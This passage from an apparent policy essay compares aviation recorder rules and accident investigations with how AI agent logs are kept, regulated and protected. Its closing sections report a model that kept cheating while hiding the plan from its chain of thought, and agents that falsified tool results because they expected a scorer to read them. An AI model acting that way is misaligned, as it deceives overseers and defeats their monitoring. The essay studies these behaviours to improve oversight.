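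The FAA's *Revisions to Digital Flight Data Recorder Rules* (1997) describes the industry's objections. The manufacturer ATR put the cost at $109,000 for each of its aircraft, well above the NTSB's upper figure. Piedmont Airlines objected to a "one size fits all" rule based on two unexplained accidents. Airbus and Embraer argued that investigators could calculate some measurements from others. The FAA replied that calculated values were less reliable, as the NTSB had found when it tried to reconstruct the rudder's movements.

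Fairchild, which made 19-seat aircraft, had a better objection. It pointed out that aircraft of this size had no history of unexplained accidents, and argued that airlines could improve safety more by spending the money on their operations. The FAA conceded that recorders do not prevent accidents by themselves and that the benefit might not be immediate, but answered that investigators need the data to identify problems before they cause another accident. That is reasonable, but it does not show that buying recorders would improve safety more than spending the same money on, say, pilot training.

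The FAA exempted a few types, including the Twin Otter, a small propeller aircraft whose main operator showed that fitting a recorder would require an extensive redesign. It adopted the new rule for nearly all other types in July 1997. Airlines had four years to upgrade existing aircraft, although the pilots' union wanted three. The first new aircraft that had to record all 88 parameters left the factory in 2002, more than eleven years after the Colorado Springs accident.

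In its 1999 report on USAir 427, the NTSB concluded that the FAA's failure to act quickly had "significantly hampered investigators", especially on the 737. The criticism is fair for the years after 1995. But the NTSB had wanted every 737 upgraded within ten months of its letter. The FAA said this would ground many aircraft and then require a second upgrade to meet the wider rules. The NTSB made its urgent request for 737 control data only after both accidents.

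The 737 rule was also delayed. The NTSB wanted 737s to record extra measurements, such as pedal force, by August 2001. The FAA proposed a rule in November 1999, in *Revisions to Digital Flight Data Recorder Regulations for Boeing 737 Airplanes* (1999), but did not adopt a final version until December 2008.

In November 2001 American Airlines Flight 587, an Airbus A300, lost its tail fin over New York after large rudder movements. Its FDR stored rudder position, but the aircraft's systems had smoothed the signal before it reached the recorder. According to the FAA's *Filtered Flight Data* (2008), the NTSB spent considerable time and resources trying to recreate the real movements. A rule therefore has to specify which measurements a recorder must store and how faithfully it must store them. AI logs have the same problem if a company keeps only a summary of the chain of thought, like the summaries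 that introduced refusals in the UK institute's experiments.

### Alaska 1282: lost audio and a missing form

Alaska Airlines Flight 1282, a 737, lost a door plug on 5 January 2024 while climbing through about 14,830 feet after leaving Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a panel that fills an unused emergency exit. Eight people had minor injuries.

The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) describes how the loss of the cockpit voice recording limited the investigation. The airline's manual required pilots to pull the recorder's circuit breaker after an accident, but the crew did not, and mechanics arrived too late to save the two-hour recording. The captain and a flight attendant had repeatedly failed to reach each other over the interphone. The rushing air was very loud, but without the recording, investigators could not tell whether faulty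 equipment or a mistake with the controls had also contributed, and these problems would need different remedies.

Investigators still found out why the plug had come off. Four bolts should have stopped it from sliding upwards over the fittings that held it in place. The bolt holes had none of the damage that bolts would have caused as the plug tore loose, so the bolts were already missing. Faint outlines around two of the holes showed that the bolts had once been in place. Lines of dust and petroleum jelly on the plug indicated that it had moved gradually upwards during earlier flights.

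The NTSB traced the removal of the bolts to Boeing's factory in September 2023. Workers had to open the plug so that a supplier could replace five faulty rivets beside it. A senior manager noted in the factory's messages that anyone removing the plug had to first create a removal record, which lists the parts to refit and the inspections to carry out. The next morning a manager wrote that a mechanic was opening the plug. No one created the record, and no one inspected the plug after it was closed.

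Badge records showed that a manager and four members of the door team had checked in at the aircraft that morning. All five said they did not know who had opened the plug, and the only team member with experience opening plugs was on leave. Boeing's instructions for deciding whether to create a removal record were more than 50 pages long. The NTSB could establish why someone was likely to omit the record, but not who had omitted it or what that person had understood.

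The missing form would have prompted an inspection, so its absence was part of the cause as well as a gap in the evidence. Change records for AI systems could also help both to prevent problems and to investigate them. A developer that had to record every change to an agent's network access might notice an open connection before a security test, and investigators could later find out who had opened it.

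### Longer recordings and who may hear them

The NTSB asked for 25-hour voice recorders in 2018, after an Air Canada jet nearly landed at San Francisco on a taxiway with four airliners on it. Since then, overwritten recordings have affected more than 20 of its investigations. The FAA proposed a rule in December 2023, a month before the Alaska accident. In May 2024, Congress required 25-hour recorders on new airliners within one year and on existing ones within six years.

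The FAA's final rule, *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026), followed in February 2026 and extends the requirement to other new aircraft that must carry a voice recorder. Fitting a 25-hour recorder costs much less during production than after an aircraft is in service. It adds at most about $5,200 to the price of a new aircraft, whereas replacing the recorders on all 23,273 existing aircraft that the FAA counted would cost about $582 million, or about $25,000 each.

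Even a recorder that holds more audio must be stopped before it overwrites an incident. In the San Francisco case, the NTSB learned of the incident after 46 hours. A voice recorder runs only while the aircraft has power, so 25 hours of audio can cover more than a day, but on a busy aircraft the recorder might still have overwritten the incident by then.

The NTSB also recommended in 2025 that the FAA require operators to have procedures for saving the audio that cover mechanics and other ground staff as well as pilots. On 1 July 2026 the FAA instead issued a safety alert, *Data Preservation for Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR)* (2026), which recommends that company manuals tell staff to pull the circuit breaker. Compliance is voluntary. The FAA had given similar advice in 2003, and Alaska's manual already included this instruction, so another recommendation seems unlikely to solve the problem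 by itself.

Under US law, the NTSB may not release the audio from a recording it holds, but it must publish the parts of the transcript it considers relevant, either at a public hearing or when it releases most of its other factual reports. In a lawsuit, a judge may grant access to more only after reviewing the material in private and finding that a party cannot get a fair trial without it. The judge must then restrict its use to that case.

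The FAA is also barred from using the recordings to fine pilots or take away their licences. But it returns the recorder to the owner after an investigation and has no authority over what the airline does with the audio. Thirty-seven commenters on the 25-hour rule raised privacy concerns. Some feared that employers would misinterpret conversations from unrelated flights, and that pilots would speak less openly in the cockpit as a result, which could be dangerous.

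### What AI law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains the most detailed general rules on AI logs. These rules apply to high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit scoring and policing.

| Provision | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Article 12 | A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| Articles 19 and 26 | The provider and the organisation using the system must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise |
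| Article 73 | The provider must report a serious incident within 15 days, or sooner in the gravest cases, and investigate it |
| Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must document and report serious incidents without undue delay |

The duties in the first three rows were due to take effect in August 2026 for most high-risk systems. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reported that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. Article 55 has applied since August 2025.

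Article 12 requires a system to log enough events to identify situations in which it may pose a risk, to monitor it after sale and to let its users monitor its operation. The article does not define "event" or mention reasoning, memory or model versions. The US recorder rules, by contrast, list the range, accuracy and sampling interval of each parameter. In 1997 the FAA changed the required resolution for acceleration from 0.01 to 0.004 g after a consultant pointed out that investigators need fine detail to see an aircraft bouncing over the joints in a runway.

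The Act sets detailed minimum logging requirements only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Their logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match and who checked the result. Such a log covers roughly the system's inputs and outputs, and in some respects less.

A provider could therefore argue that logging only inputs and outputs satisfies Article 12. This is plausible for a system that scores job applications one at a time, but weaker for an agent, because a log without tool calls would miss many of the situations that create risk. Even if a regulator insisted on tool calls, little in the article's wording clearly requires logging the chain of thought or the contents of memory.

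The Act requires companies to keep only the logs under their control, so it does not give a customer access to an opaque hop. The six-month retention period may also be too short. Xtra's repair records were 13 months old when investigators needed them, and Anthropic did not find its January 2026 incident until August. The Act might not have covered Anthropic's agents or Birch's, since it generally excludes testing before a product reaches the market, and booking travel is not a high-risk use.

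After a serious incident, Article 73 requires a provider to tell the authorities before investigating in a way that alters the system and could affect later findings about the cause. This resembles the duty in air accident investigations to leave wreckage undisturbed, but it does not clearly stop a company from routinely deleting old logs.

### The code of practice, standards and US rules

A code of practice adds detail to Article 55 for general-purpose models. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Ezell and colleagues noted that its third draft required signatories to report the chain of events behind an incident, as far as they could reconstruct it, and to include an analysis of the root cause, but objected that the EU had not explained how to do the analysis or what information to base it on.

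The final version, published in July 2025, is more specific. The analysis should describe the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them, including the inputs and any failure of the safeguards. Signatories must keep this documentation for at least five years. An input-output log would cover the outputs but often not the contributing factors, as the Birch example shows. The code gives companies a reason to keep richer records, but it doesn't list which records they must already have when an incident occurs. A company that kept few records could still comply by honestly reporting that it could not find the cause.

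Technical standards might fill in some of the detail. International bodies have been developing one for AI system logs, ISO/IEC 24970. Once the EU formally adopts a standard for this purpose, a company that follows it is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirement. The committee that writes the standard may therefore have more influence than Article 12 over what an agent's log contains. The delay in preparing standards was one of the EU's reasons for postponing the high-risk rules.

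California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required developers of the most capable models to report critical safety incidents since January 2026. They have 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short description, and state whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. New York has passed a similar law with a 72-hour deadline. Neither law specifies what an agent's log must contain, so a developer could report an incident on time without having a record that explains it.

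### Proposals for richer records

In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that every robot and autonomous system carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder. The recorder would continuously store sensor readings and relevant data about the machine's internal status. They argued that investigators would need it to discover why a robot had caused an accident, and that the public would be unlikely to trust robots without one.

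The Uber investigation supports their argument, because investigators relied on the internal state recorded in the car's log. The proposal is harder to apply to a language model, because nobody has agreed on which of an agent's internal parameters should be recorded.

The records that Ezell and colleagues recommend, such as component logs and tool states, suit current agents better. Public incident reports could contain redacted logs, and investigators could ask for complete ones.

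They also propose that developers store full logs for a limited period by default and extend it when an incident needs investigation. Developers would keep logs longer from the start if an agent could spend money, use a person's accounts or work with dangerous information. In 2025, Anthropic already kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after it detected a violation of its usage policies.

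Like a voice recorder, such a policy can lose evidence before anyone asks for it. OpenAI connected its agents with the Hugging Face attack a week after they lost access, so a 30-day period would have been long enough, but it would have been much too short for Anthropic's January incident. A company could reduce this risk by keeping a small part of each record for several years, such as the model version, the tool calls and their times, and deleting the rest sooner. The short record would not explain most incidents, but it could show that one had happened.

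Someone also has to decide when to freeze the full record. At OpenAI, staff saw warning signs for weeks without recognising how serious they were. US aviation law deals with this by listing events that operators must report immediately, including some in which nobody is hurt, such as certain near-collisions on runways. A similar list for agents might include using credentials that no one gave them or reaching a system outside their task. Software could then freeze the records without waiting for someone to recognise a serious incident, although it would also preserve records of many false alarms.

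### Storage, privacy and zero retention

Storing text is cheap. A transcript of five million tokens takes up about 20 megabytes. If cloud storage costs 2 cents per gigabyte a month, keeping it for six months costs about a quarter of a cent. At that price, the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched would cost roughly $10,000 a month to store if they averaged one megabyte.

Activations take far more space than text. If a model has 100 layers and computes 10,000 numbers in each layer for every token, at two bytes per number, it produces 2 megabytes of activations per token. Storing them for the same transcript would take 10 terabytes and cost about $200 a month. A company that keeps the model and the full text can usually recompute something close to the original activations, so a law requiring it to keep them all would be expensive and add little. The cost of storing tool states, screenshots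 and retired models falls between that of text and activations. Protecting and searching the archive may cost more than storing it.

Privacy is a more serious objection. Voice recorders capture people at work who know the microphone is there, but an agent that reads email may record the medical or financial details of people who never agreed to use it. A large archive of such records is also attractive to thieves. In May 2025 a US court hearing The New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had deleted. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, and the requirement to keep saving new conversations ended that September.

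Freezing only the records connected with an incident would reduce this problem, and legislators could add limits like those on cockpit audio. They might let investigators read the full record but publish only the relevant parts, and forbid its use in advertising or training. But copying the rules for voice recorders might not be enough, because they restrict the government more than the airline, and users of AI systems may most want to restrict the company that keeps the logs.

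OpenAI and Anthropic offer approved businesses zero-retention agreements, under which they store none of the customer's data by default unless the law requires it. Ezell and colleagues accept that these agreements may make a full investigation impossible. They suggest that strict conditions on who qualifies could reduce some kinds of incident, such as misuse. Vetting customers would do much less to prevent accidents, since an honest bank's agent can still make a mistaken payment.

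It may be better for the customer to keep the log. A bank, for example, already has to protect its clients' data and could store the agent's inputs, outputs and tool results. It would not normally have the full chain of thought, but the developer could supply that in encrypted form. OpenAI already returns encrypted reasoning to some zero-retention customers so that their next request can continue from it. Investigators could read the reasoning only if the developer kept the key and the customer kept the file. Either could prevent an investigation by losing its part, so the law would need to bind both.

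### Trade secrets and hidden reasoning

Developers also object that full records would expose trade secrets. Competitors could learn from a model's reasoning or use it to train their own systems. This is a good reason not to publish transcripts, but a weak reason to withhold them from investigators. The NTSB used Boeing's design documents even though they were commercially sensitive. US law allows the agency to publish a trade secret only in limited circumstances, such as when this is necessary to protect health and safety. For AI, Ezell and colleagues suggest giving investigators access on company premises or through restricted connections. METR's work at OpenAI shows that outsiders can read unredacted transcripts this way, but it also shows the danger of letting the company decide what outsiders may publish.

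The most troubling objection to richer recording is that it could make the records less reliable. Ezell and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI researchers penalised a model for reasoning about cheating. The model continued to cheat but learned to leave the plan out of its chain of thought. If regulators and courts read chains of thought, developers will have a reason to train models to write ones that look harmless. They might do so without intending to deceive anyone, for example by rewarding reasoning that looks professional.

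The pilots who objected to 25-hour recorders raised a similar concern about self-censorship. A pilot may speak less freely just because the microphone is on, but storing a transcript does not change the model that produced it. The danger arises when the stored reasoning affects how the model is rewarded. A law could therefore require developers to keep the chain of thought while forbidding them to reward or penalise what it contains. Developers could then no longer train models to keep private or dangerous information out of their reasoning, but they could filter what users see and leave the original unchanged for investigators.

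That would not remove the risk completely. OpenAI's agents falsified tool results merely because they expected a scorer to read their transcripts. Models may also learn about recording laws from their training text. Records independent of the agent's own account, such as a separate log of what each tool did, would still be useful if the reasoning became less candid. Investigators would need a developer's training records to find out whether it had rewarded harmless-looking reasoning.
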